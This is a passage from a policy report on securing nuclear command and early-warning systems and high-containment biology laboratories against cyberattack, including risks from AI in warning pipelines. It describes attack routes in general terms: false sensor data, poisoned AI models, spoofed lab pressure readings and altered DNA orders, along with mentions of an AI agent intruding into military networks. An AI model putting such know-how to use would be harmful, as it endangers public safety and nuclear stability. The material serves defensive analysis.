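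Western writers often call Perimeter "Dead Hand" and sometimes describe it as fully automatic, but more detailed accounts include the bunker crew. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was still in service. The public does not know what sensors and software it now uses, what its crew does or whether it operates in peacetime. These gaps matter because the system treats silence from the leadership as one sign of an attack. A cyberattack meant only to cut Russian communications could therefore satisfy one of the conditions for a launch.

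Outsiders know even less about other states. China long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, a barrier no hacker could overcome remotely, but it may now keep warheads on some missiles. Pakistan says its weapons have coded locks, but nobody outside the country has been able to check. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. It is unclear whether North Korea has equipment that could carry out such a strike without human action.

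### New software and new connections

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which HSToday's *Preparing for a Bad Day* describes as more than 200 ground, air and space systems. One of them used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Keeping old equipment for safety can be expensive. That system cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because spare parts were hard to find.

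The new equipment will contain far more software. The F-35, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs, needs at least 8 million lines of code, far too many for anyone to prove correct as seL4's developers did with their kernel.

Modernisation will also remove much of the old system's isolation. The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman with a missile called Sentinel, and one of its advisers has said future nuclear systems will be connected to networks. A 2017 Pentagon report advised against making new nuclear equipment "networked by default".

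Knight-Boyle expects these changes to make American NC3 more vulnerable to cyberattack. Hays is more hopeful about speed and resilience, but sees a particular risk where old and new components meet. He also warns that the military is deploying large satellite networks, some of them commercial, faster than officials can decide how to certify them for nuclear use. Some of these satellites may contribute data to nuclear decisions without having passed the tests that older ones did.

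The military also wants to use AI in the new system. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, General Anthony Cotton says that AI should improve human decisions but never make them. Congress has since adopted a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the authentication of orders and the requirement that people act before a launch. The policy rules out an AI that turns the launch keys, but it is less clear how it applies to an AI that checks messages and tells the crew which ones are genuine, because people readily follow automated advice.

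Security is cheapest to add at the start. Borja cites a review which found that most errors in safety-critical software arise during design, and that engineers usually discover them later, when they cost more to fix. Designers who want to keep the old system's isolation therefore have to make that decision before other equipment depends on the new connections.

### Could hackers launch a missile?

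Many specialists think a remote launch by hackers is implausible. The attacker would need genuine codes, a way to deliver a convincing order, and either the cooperation of several people or a way to bypass them. The president's code reportedly exists only in physical form, so hackers could not steal it from a computer. Knight-Boyle, who is otherwise critical of the American system, considers a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely. Jack Weinstein, the Air Force general then responsible for nuclear policy, told VICE News that hacking was "not something I'm concerned about".

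Others reply that outsiders can't know. After the Wyoming failure, President Obama ordered a review of whether hackers could launch American missiles. The resulting 88-page report, "Red Domino", has remained classified since 2011, and people familiar with it disagree about what it found. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a reprint of an article by Blair, claims that the investigators found internet connections at missile silos through which hackers could have disabled the missiles. But Robert Morris, a retired colonel who helped write the report, says that "everything came back clean".

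Red Domino also covered only land-based missiles. In 2013 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that nobody had yet carried out a full cyber inspection of the rest of the nuclear arsenal. Government auditors described testers taking control of new weapons systems with simple tools, and Borja adds that the auditors confirmed their study included nuclear systems. They did not name the systems or explain whether the flaws related to launching a weapon.

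Those who doubt that an attacker could launch today's American missiles remotely are probably right. Even Blair's claim about Red Domino concerns disabling missiles, which requires much less than launching them. But the sceptics' confidence depends on official descriptions of a system that outsiders can't test, and it doesn't extend to Sentinel or to other countries' systems. Secrecy helps keep an AI from practising on a copy of the equipment, but it also keeps independent specialists from finding mistakes. Officials could reduce this problem by giving more outsiders security clearances and by publishing how many serious flaws are found and fixed, without describing the flaws.

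An attacker might not need to defeat any of these safeguards. If a false warning persuades the president to order a launch, the codes will be genuine and the crews will have every reason to obey.

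## Protecting early warning and the decision to launch

Early-warning systems detect missiles in flight so that leaders can respond before the missiles land. An attacker who cannot launch a weapon could try to provoke a leader into launching one by making such a system report an attack that is not happening. The danger is greatest if a state is prepared to launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes.

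An attacker could corrupt warning data, cut communications or fabricate events. Leaders who lose contact with their forces may suspect that a strike has begun, even if warning systems show no missiles. A fabricated event, such as a fake video of a rival leader announcing an attack, would make people more likely to interpret an ambiguous signal as a real attack.

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that corrupting data is the most dangerous of these attacks. An attacker who cuts the power to a warning centre must contend with backup generators, and cutting its communication links often requires physical access to them. False data leaves the system appearing to work normally. Even if officers detect it, it can do harm because they may then distrust all their other readings.

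### From launch to decision

American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground-based radars detect the missile a few minutes later, once it has risen above their horizon, by bouncing radio waves off it. The two methods rely on different physics, so a reflection that resembles engine heat in satellite data does not produce a radar echo. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. Officers at command centres then compare the alert with other sources, such as radar aircraft, and judge how confident they are. If the threat still looks real, they hold a conference with the president, who decides how to respond.

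A second sensor is valuable only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that satellites and radars would each always detect an attack but also give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the satellites report an attack before the radars could have detected anything, the chance that it is real is about 1 percent. If the radars then report it too, and the two systems' false alarms are independent, the chance rises to 91 percent. But if shared software makes both systems report a false attack on one day in 10,000, then even when both report an attack, the chance that it is real is only 9 percent.

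The attacker can also wait for a severe crisis, when officers might reasonably put the chance of a real attack at 1 in 1,000 before any alarm. The satellite alarm that should make them 1 percent confident of an attack on a quiet day should then make them about 50 percent confident, even without radar confirmation.

Shared software is becoming more important. Data from all the sensors in a modern warning network flows into a few processing centres, which are much more valuable targets than any single sensor. Schneider writes that these networks have so many sensors that corrupting one achieves little, because computers can compare its data with the rest and discard the error.

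AI already does some of this processing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine warning data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes newer projects. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software that learns to recognise false missile tracks from an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would find connections analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

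| Stage | AI or automation in use | AI in development or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by satellites and radars | Algorithms that separate warheads from other objects | Machine learning that discards false tracks |
| Combining the data | Rule-based AI | AI that finds hidden connections between sources |
| Assessment by officers | Software that describes possible threats | Comparison with the heat of earlier launches, and detection of faulty sensors |
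| Conference | Software that presents options and their consequences | AI that recommends options |
| Decision | None known in the United States | None that American policy would allow |

These tools also give attackers new targets. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that someone could distort a model's analysis of warnings by tampering with its training data or by feeding it misleading inputs later. Large models are hard to understand, so the errors might spread before anyone noticed.

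### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

| Alarm | What the screens showed | Cause | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A massive Soviet missile attack | Data from a test scenario got into the live warning computers | Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Two missiles from submarines, then 200, then none, then more | A faulty chip in a communications device | The numbers made no sense, command centres saw different things, and the sensors showed no attack |
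| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | One missile, then four more | Sunlight reflected from clouds | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and radars later detected nothing |

The 1979 check worked because officers could look at the sensor data without using the computer that had gone wrong. It would work in an automated system only if officers could still see the data independently. If one AI system processes all the data and also writes the summary, a test scenario that gets into it could contaminate everything the officers see. After the 1979 alarm, the United States moved its testing to a separate site, which prevents a repeat of that accident but does not stop someone from deliberately inserting false data.

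In 1980 the error was absurd enough for people to notice. AI might well catch such a fault sooner, and Agahi suggests using it to look for this kind of odd reading. But software that reconciled the inconsistent numbers before displaying them would remove the best clue to the fault. A competent attacker would also make the false numbers consistent.

Petrov's check is the hardest to automate. The computer rated its warning as highly reliable, and he had no radar evidence either way. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. He also thought his colleagues, who had only military training, would have reported an attack.

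An automated system that passed on every high-confidence warning would lack the check that Petrov's judgment provided. Engineers could program in the rule that a real attack would be large, but an attacker who learned of the rule could fake a large one. The rule could also lead officers to dismiss a small strike that was real. Petrov was right, but designers cannot count on a safeguard that depends on who is on duty.

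Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a stronger safety culture has made false alarms and accidents much less likely. His examples mostly concern warheads and fuel, which are safer than they were. They are weaker evidence about warning computers, which now contain far more software.

### West Point cadets and algorithms

An officer's willingness to overrule an AI warning, as Petrov overruled his computer, depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated systems. Students in Skitka's flight simulator experiment showed this bias, but soldiers may behave differently.

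*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a survey experiment conducted in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. They tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to error in using the advice than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to the level warranted.

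The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off among people who knew most, which suggests that a short introductory course on AI might be worse than no course.

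The West Point result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of how people would act during a missile alarm. The survey took about 12 minutes, nobody's life depended on it, and the reward was a tiny amount of course credit. The public also answered at least two years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI, so military training may not explain the whole difference. The researchers say they cannot prove it does.

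Older research is more worrying for early warning. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A good warning system is right almost every day for decades, so its operators get very little practice at doubting it. Realistic drills with false alarms could give them some of that practice, as long as the drill data cannot reach the live system.

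Trusting a computer system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say this happened partly because the crew, under extreme stress, rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

### How far AI should enter nuclear command

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising NC3. He wanted it to process data and speed up information sharing with allies, while people made the final decision. He also called for research into the chains of errors it might cause. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, argues on ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout NC3 because it will improve detection so much. In his view, only the decision to use nuclear weapons must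 stay with the president.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme, doubts that the decision to launch can be neatly separated from the information behind it. Writing for the Arms Control Association, he warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and weapons systems could shape a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing, and that an error in one model could spread to others and grow. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. In September 2025, he considered language models too brittle and opaque for this work. They have become much more capable since, but a president would still need to know which parts of a briefing came from a language model.

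Shanahan also saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that AI is already there. They probably disagree less about the facts than about whether old rule-based programs count as AI, which any treaty or policy on the subject would have to settle.

In "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability" (2024), the defence researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, operations, office work and intelligence analysis, although work on protecting NC3 from cyberattack continued. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis is one of the indirect routes that worry Shanahan.

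The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the lack of a procedure for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. Its workshop found no American guidance or measurements for making that decision, or for comparing AI with other changes that might work equally well. Participants also said that faster analysis might encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict, rather than give a president more time to think, as supporters often say it would.

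The organisation's workshop summary lists early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, at least for older AI, while its memo lists it among the high-stakes uses. For newer AI, the memo's classification is more persuasive, because the workshop considered AI less worrying when people have time to check its output, and in a missile alarm they may have only minutes.

Some states may want to automate the launch itself to make their threats more believable, since a human leader might shrink from a suicidal war but a computer would not. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against countries that came to Estonia's aid. They were randomly assigned to read a threat that was vague, explicitly nuclear,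 or explicitly nuclear and backed by an automated launch system. Automation made the threat more believable or more effective in at least some respects in all three samples, though the paper calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

The public also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the members of parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, do not recommend automation, and they warn that this apparent advantage could tempt states to adopt it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, however, argue that the United States needs an automated system, its own version of Russia's Perimeter, to deter a surprise attack. Whatever its purpose, a fully automated system would have no one like Petrov to doubt a false warning, so an attacker who could corrupt its sensor data would not also have to deceive a person.

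### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. Cold War strategists feared that a small nuclear power might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that AI makes catalytic war more plausible, because a third party without nuclear weapons could provoke one by manipulating information.

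Johnson's main example dates from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said that the report was false, and nothing more happened. The case shows that a crude forgery can fool a senior official, but an angry tweet is still far from a launch. To provoke a launch, a third party would probably have to combine a forgery with false sensor data during a real crisis. Johnson thinks that interfering with early-warning systems is beyond most non-state groups, but expects AI to make it easier.

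An intrusion can also provoke a nuclear war even if the intruder forges nothing. Most American NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. In a conventional war, one state might break into the other's communications satellites to disrupt its ships and aircraft. If those satellites also carry nuclear orders, the victim may conclude that the intruder is planning a first strike and trying to prevent retaliation. An intruder who only wants to read messages may need the same access as a saboteur, and so may alarm the victim just as much.

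Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce this confusion, but Schneider argues that an attacker who is sure a network is purely nuclear, and that it depends on a few large hubs, has a stronger incentive to disable it deliberately before striking. She considers a separate network with many small, well-connected nodes the most resilient design, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

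There is evidence that such fears are exaggerated. Schneider's review of studies of past cyber operations, conventional wars, war games and surveys suggests that cyberattacks do not usually make crises more violent and that states often respond with restraint. But no publicly known attack has blinded a nuclear power's warning system during a crisis, so the historical record offers less reassurance about such an attack than about ordinary espionage.

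### What a rival can verify

Several measures could make a false warning less dangerous. For most of them, a state can test its own equipment but cannot prove to a rival that it has done what it promised.

| Remedy | What the owner can test | What a rival can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Longer decision time | Whether its forces could still respond after waiting | Physical steps, such as removing warheads from missiles, if inspectors have access |
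| Independent sensors | Whether each type works when the others and any shared software are off | Very little, unless the two states share data |
| Crisis hotlines | Whether messages get through | The same, because both states take part in the test |
| Human-control pledges | Whether any route to launch lacks a human step | Almost nothing |
| A promise not to hack NC3 | What its own hackers are doing | Some violations, if it discovers them, but never full compliance |

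Giving leaders more time to decide is probably the strongest protection against false data. If a president waits to retaliate until warheads have landed, a faked attack will not trigger a launch, because no warheads will land. However, a real attack might destroy land-based missiles and kill the leaders before they respond. The United States can rely on submarines to retaliate, while a state without them has more to lose by waiting. A leader can adopt this policy without anyone else's agreement, but rivals cannot verify that the leader will follow it. Removing warheads from missiles is easier to verify, although putting them back during a crisis could look like preparation for war. Inspections have also become harder to arrange since the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

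Independent sensors give the most protection if some officers see data that has not passed through the shared software. States could also exchange warning data, so that each could check whether the other's sensors had detected the same launch. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow for this purpose, but it never opened.

Hotlines are the easiest remedy to test. Operators of the link between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, exchange test messages around the clock. The link carries text rather than voice, which makes a deepfake less useful. But a working line does not ensure that anyone will answer. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September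 2026 to a new link. It might help if an AI agent broke into a military network and its home government wanted to explain. It is unclear whether officers could use the link within the few minutes of a missile alarm.

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this pledge. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was narrower, with the White House affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). An AI that gave a leader false information would violate the spirit of the American promise, but arguably not the wording of the joint statement.

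Vaddi, who worked on the Biden–Xi statement, describes it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, not as an agreement. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the statement was not prompted by fear that either country was about to give AI control over nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Russia, which owns Perimeter, was the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that had made no such statement by 2025.

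The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that no "major military operation" should start without a person being involved. He did not define "major" or "involved", so someone who approves an AI's recommendation after two seconds could count as involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the general principle into operational safeguards. That would mean revealing something about how their command systems work, which they have good reason to keep secret.

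In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that major powers agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Such an agreement would help keep states from mistaking spying for preparation to strike. But states would give up real advantages, because intelligence from these systems can reassure a government that its rival is not about to attack, and some military planners hope to disable enemy missiles before launch. The parties would also have to decide whether the agreement covered satellites and networks that also serve conventional forces, and they might have to reveal which ones do.

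Nobody can verify that a rival is not hiding in a network, and a third party could plant malware to make one side appear to have cheated. However, a government can limit its own hackers without waiting for a treaty. It could require a senior official to approve any operation that might touch a rival's NC3, and forbid AI agents from choosing such targets. The rival would still have to take the policy on trust, but fewer intrusions would give it less reason to suspect a first strike.

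## Securing containment laboratories and automated biology equipment

Scientists in a containment laboratory can almost always stop work and wait, whereas officers watching for missiles may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Waiting is safe only as long as the building keeps the pathogen inside. Most of the equipment that does this is mechanically simple, but laboratories increasingly control it by computer.

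### Walls, airflow and waste

Scientists open samples inside a biological safety cabinet, a partly enclosed workbench with a fan that draws air away from the scientists and through a fine filter. The cabinet stands in a sealed room behind an airlock with interlocked doors. Exhaust fans keep the room's pressure low by removing more air than supply fans put in, and filters clean the air on its way out. Solid waste goes through a steam steriliser, and the most dangerous laboratories also sterilise their liquid waste before it reaches the sewer. At biosafety level 4, staff either wear sealed suits supplied with air through a hose or handle the pathogen through gloves fixed into a sealed cabinet.

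Containment barriers have failed without a cyberattack. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, said workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus reached farms near the British laboratories at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains. Spending on cybersecurity therefore competes with spending on filters and pipes, which may matter just as much.

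A laboratory's walls and filters work without a network, but its airflow often depends on one. Many laboratories have a building automation system, a set of networked controls that can run the ventilation, room pressure, temperature, power and door locks. In *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories* (2023), Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues point out that connecting more equipment to this system gives staff better warning of faults but also gives an intruder more to interfere with. (Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological facilities, equipment, materials and data from digital attack.) Most safety cabinets are still offline, although at least one manufacturer sells a model that staff can monitor over Wi-Fi.

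A laboratory's building drawings also need protection. Reed and Dunaway (2019) observe in *Cyberbiosecurity Implications for the Laboratory of the Future* that floor plans and engineering diagrams show where a laboratory keeps its pathogens, alarms and waste pipes. They add that few organisations realise they lose control of these documents once contractors have copies.

### A lost network and a false pressure reading

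Fans might hold a 100-cubic-metre laboratory at 30 pascals below the corridor, a difference equal to the pressure of about 3 millimetres of water. Air then flows in through every gap, which keeps airborne particles inside. But only about 30 litres of extra air would bring the room back to corridor pressure, so this protection disappears within seconds once the exhaust fan stops.

If the exhaust fan stopped and the supply fan kept running, laboratory air would be pushed into the corridor. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the main American guidance, says that air at the containment barrier must not reverse direction when equipment fails. Designers usually achieve this by wiring the fans together so that the supply fan loses power when no exhaust air is moving.

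In a well-designed laboratory, each room's controller keeps the fans running if the building network fails, and only the central screens go blank. If the controllers fail too, the fans stop and metal dampers in the air ducts spring shut to seal the room. Staff close their samples, leave by the usual decontamination route and keep everyone out until a gauge shows that air is flowing inward again. In June 2007, lightning cut the power to a new level 4 building at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where work with pathogens had not yet begun, and the backup generators did not start for about an hour.

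A false reading is more dangerous because nobody knows to leave. The control screen can show the laboratory at 30 pascals below the corridor when the real difference is zero, and any alarm that relies on the same sensor stays silent. A mechanical gauge beside the door still shows the real difference. It compares the air pressure on the two sides of the wall through a pair of tubes and needs no electricity, but it helps only when somebody looks at it. If staff read it every two hours, a failure that starts at a random moment will go unnoticed for an hour on average. A separate pressure switch, wired to its own battery and horn, can warn them within seconds.

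| Safeguard | If the network is lost | If the network shows a false pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Room controller | Keeps the fans running, if it can work alone | May hold the room at the wrong pressure |
| Central alarm | May report only a lost connection | Stays silent |
| Mechanical gauge | Shows the real difference | Shows the real difference, if somebody looks |
| Separate switch and horn | Sounds if the pressure fails | Sounds if the pressure fails |
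| Spring-shut dampers | Close if they lose power | Stay open unless the separate switch also controls them |
| Exhaust filters | Clean any air that passes through them | Clean any air that passes through them |

The pressure alarm's horn needs a short delay, because opening a door also disturbs the pressure and staff soon ignore an alarm that sounds whenever someone enters. Staff also need a rule for when the gauge and the screen disagree. It is safer to require them to stop work first and investigate afterward, because students in Skitka's flight simulator often followed the computer even though they knew their instruments were right.

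Incorrect air pressure does not release a pathogen by itself if the samples are closed. Someone would also have to spill a pathogen in a way that gets past the safety cabinet, which an intruder usually can't arrange over a network. If such a spill happens once in every 1,000 working hours, and a false reading hides a pressure failure for one hour, the chance of a spill in that hour is 0.1 percent. If the failure stays hidden for 160 working hours, about a month, the chance rises to 15 percent. Quick detection therefore greatly reduces the risk even when it cannot prevent the intrusion. The odds could be worse if the cabinet sends its air out through the building's exhaust ducts, because the same intrusion might weaken both barriers, or if a robot handles the samples, because an intruder who controls it can cause a spill.

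Crawford and colleagues also warn that electronic doors might lock people inside if the building system failed. Exit doors should open by hand from the inside and sound an alarm when opened this way. This slightly weakens containment, but staff who fear being trapped will find ways to keep doors open that weaken it more.

### Doors, freezers and data

A thief would prefer not to disturb the airflow, because that would attract attention. If an intruder adds a name to the list of authorised staff, an electronic door will open for that person's badge. But a guard with printed photographs of authorised staff would notice the stranger, and a mechanical lock on the freezer would still need a key. Crawford and colleagues found few ways a digital attack could lead to the theft of a dangerous sample, and thought such a theft unlikely but serious enough to plan for. An intruder could also use an inventory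 to find out which laboratory holds a particular pathogen, so the records should be confidential as well as accurate.

An inventory can be wrong for decades even if no one tampers with it. Officially, only two laboratories in the world still had smallpox in 2014, but that year staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six vials of it from the 1950s that no record listed. At least two contained live virus.

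Counting every vial is slow and warms the samples. If a freezer holds 5,000 vials in 100 boxes and each box has a numbered seal, staff can check the 100 seals and open only the boxes whose seals have changed. This works only if the seal numbers are kept on paper or somewhere else that an intruder in the database cannot reach. Neither counting vials nor checking seals reveals that somebody has refilled a vial with water, so a laboratory with irreplaceable or very dangerous stocks might also test a few vials at random.

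Software can make the inventory harder to alter unnoticed. Each new entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, calculated from its contents. If someone later changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder with full control could recalculate every fingerprint, so the laboratory should copy the latest one to an outside system each day, perhaps through a data diode, or print it. These records reveal later changes, but a dishonest scientist could still make a false entry.

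Laboratories can lock samples in a freezer, but research data has no equivalent barrier. Crawford and colleagues note that nothing else protects the data once an intruder gets past the digital safeguards. Some of it describes mutations that make a pathogen spread more easily, and nobody can recover a copied file the way police might recover a stolen vial. The safest place for such data is a computer with no outside connection, although the best protection may be not to produce the most dangerous results.

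Hidden changes to data can also do harm. They could lead a diagnostic laboratory to give patients the wrong treatment or miss the start of an outbreak, or a vaccine factory to release a bad batch. Backups help only if somebody notices the change before the altered version replaces all the old copies. For important results, staff can save the instrument's original output on write-once media and check a sample of it against the database.

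### Recorded attacks and missing evidence

The closest public case to an attack on containment happened in 2021, when hackers got into equipment at the University of Oxford's Division of Structural Biology. They showed that they could control pumps and pressure and switch off a pressure alarm. It was not a high-containment laboratory, and nobody reported a release. But the incident shows that intruders had reached this kind of equipment in a working laboratory before AI could do much of the work for them.

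Other attacks have stopped work or damaged trust. In 2017 NotPetya, destructive malware that spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine, halted production of several drugs and vaccines at the pharmaceutical company Merck. Reed and Dunaway report that Merck borrowed $240 million worth of a vaccine from the CDC's stockpile. Estimates of the total cost range from almost $1 billion to $1.4 billion. In 2021 hackers leaked documents they had stolen from the European Medicines Agency about a COVID-19 vaccine, after altering some of them. In 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which analyses blood for hospitals in London. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one later said that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

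No public report describes a digital attack that released a pathogen or helped somebody steal one. This is only partly reassuring, because some attacks need not be reported. Reed and Dunaway knew of no such attacks on American laboratories with the most tightly regulated pathogens, but they add that these laboratories must report the loss, theft or release of a pathogen but need not report its destruction by a hacker. They knew of no rule requiring other laboratories to report such events to anyone. American law also withholds from the public much of what companies tell the government about their weaknesses.

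There is little research on putting cyberbiosecurity into practice in laboratories. A search of five databases, published in 2026, found only 30 relevant articles, of which 17 were literature reviews and two were primary studies. About three-quarters of the articles focused on biotechnology, manufacturing and medical technology, and only a minority mentioned high-containment laboratories.

Crawford and colleagues produced one of the most detailed analyses, though only on paper. They listed the connected equipment in research, diagnostic and vaccine-making laboratories, then considered what would happen if an intruder read, altered or blocked each item. They sorted the results into harm to workers, public health, security, science and finances. This method helps identify what needs protection, but it gives no probabilities, and the analysis leaves out laboratories that work with live animals.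 Nobody seems to have published a test attack on a working containment laboratory. Booz Allen's experiment on real industrial controllers is probably better evidence of what AI could do to the ventilation fans than anything in the biological literature.

### The American select-agent rules

The United States regulates laboratories that hold "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health or farming. Regulations in the eCFR require each laboratory to restrict outside connections to the systems that manage its security, give staff only the computer access they need, guard against malicious code, install updates regularly and have a backup in case its access controls or records fail. The government last amended these provisions in 2017.

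The security requirements in the US select agent regulations mainly cover doors, cameras and records. A separate provision requires a biosafety plan good enough to contain the pathogen, but it does not mention the computers that run the ventilation. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2017) partly fills this gap. It says that laboratories must protect industrial controls, such as those for power, ventilation and waste water, from interference.

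Its advice on how to do so is weak. The guidance says that these controls "should function inside the network", behind the same antivirus software and firewalls as the laboratory's other computers. An old fan controller probably cannot run antivirus software, and if it is on the office network, someone who gets past the office firewall can reach the fans. American reactor rules instead put vital controls in a separate inner zone. The guidance also says that ordinary commercial antivirus products are typically sufficient for most laboratories, and that Microsoft's own firewall is typically enough to satisfy the rules. That advice may have been reasonable in 2017, but it is hard to defend now that AI models have solved the Zero Energy range.

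The physical security rules are much stricter than the digital ones. Laboratories with the most dangerous select agents need at least three barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance, and the virus must be kept in tamper-evident storage behind at least four barriers. The rules set no minimum number of digital barriers and no deadline for responding to a digital intrusion.

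The inventory rules could also let a theft go unnoticed. Laboratories must record who moves each sample and when, and staff must report any sign that somebody has altered a record. But the rules require a complete count only when a collection moves, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. If an intruder hides a theft by altering the record, the laboratory may never do the count that would reveal it. Laboratories can close this gap by doing complete counts on a regular schedule.

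Reform has been slow. The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) announced proposals that included changes to the biosafety and security requirements. The final rule that December, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, updated the list of pathogens and left the other changes to a separate rule. Most countries have done less. *Cyberbiosecurity* (Mazeaud and Kastelic, 2025), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found that only 20 of the 187 parties to the treaty banning biological weapons had any cyberbiosecurity measures, some of which were general laws on critical infrastructure.

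### Where an order becomes biological material

Some laboratories, known as "cloud labs", let anyone with an account send instructions over the internet for robots to carry out an experiment. Companies also make DNA from sequences that customers upload, and benchtop synthesisers let scientists make it in their own buildings. These services turn a file into biological material, so they are natural places to check what the file contains and who sent it.

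An intruder might also alter a legitimate order for synthetic DNA. Mazeaud and Kastelic cite research showing that an attacker could do this remotely, so that the DNA encoded something harmful. A digital signature can protect the order on its way to the machine. The scientist's security key signs the exact sequence, quantity and recipient, and the machine will not start if even one letter has changed. But a compromised computer may display one sequence to the scientist and submit another for signing. The laboratory can guard against this by showing the order again on a separate device before the scientist signs, and by testing the DNA when it arrives.

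A signed order can still be harmful, for example if an AI agent has permission to use the scientist's key. Screening software therefore compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It should run as late as possible, so that nobody can alter the order afterwards. The supplier also checks that the customer exists and has a good reason for wanting the material. If the software flags an order, a specialist decides whether to release it.

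| Control | What it protects against | What it leaves to other controls |
|---|---|---|
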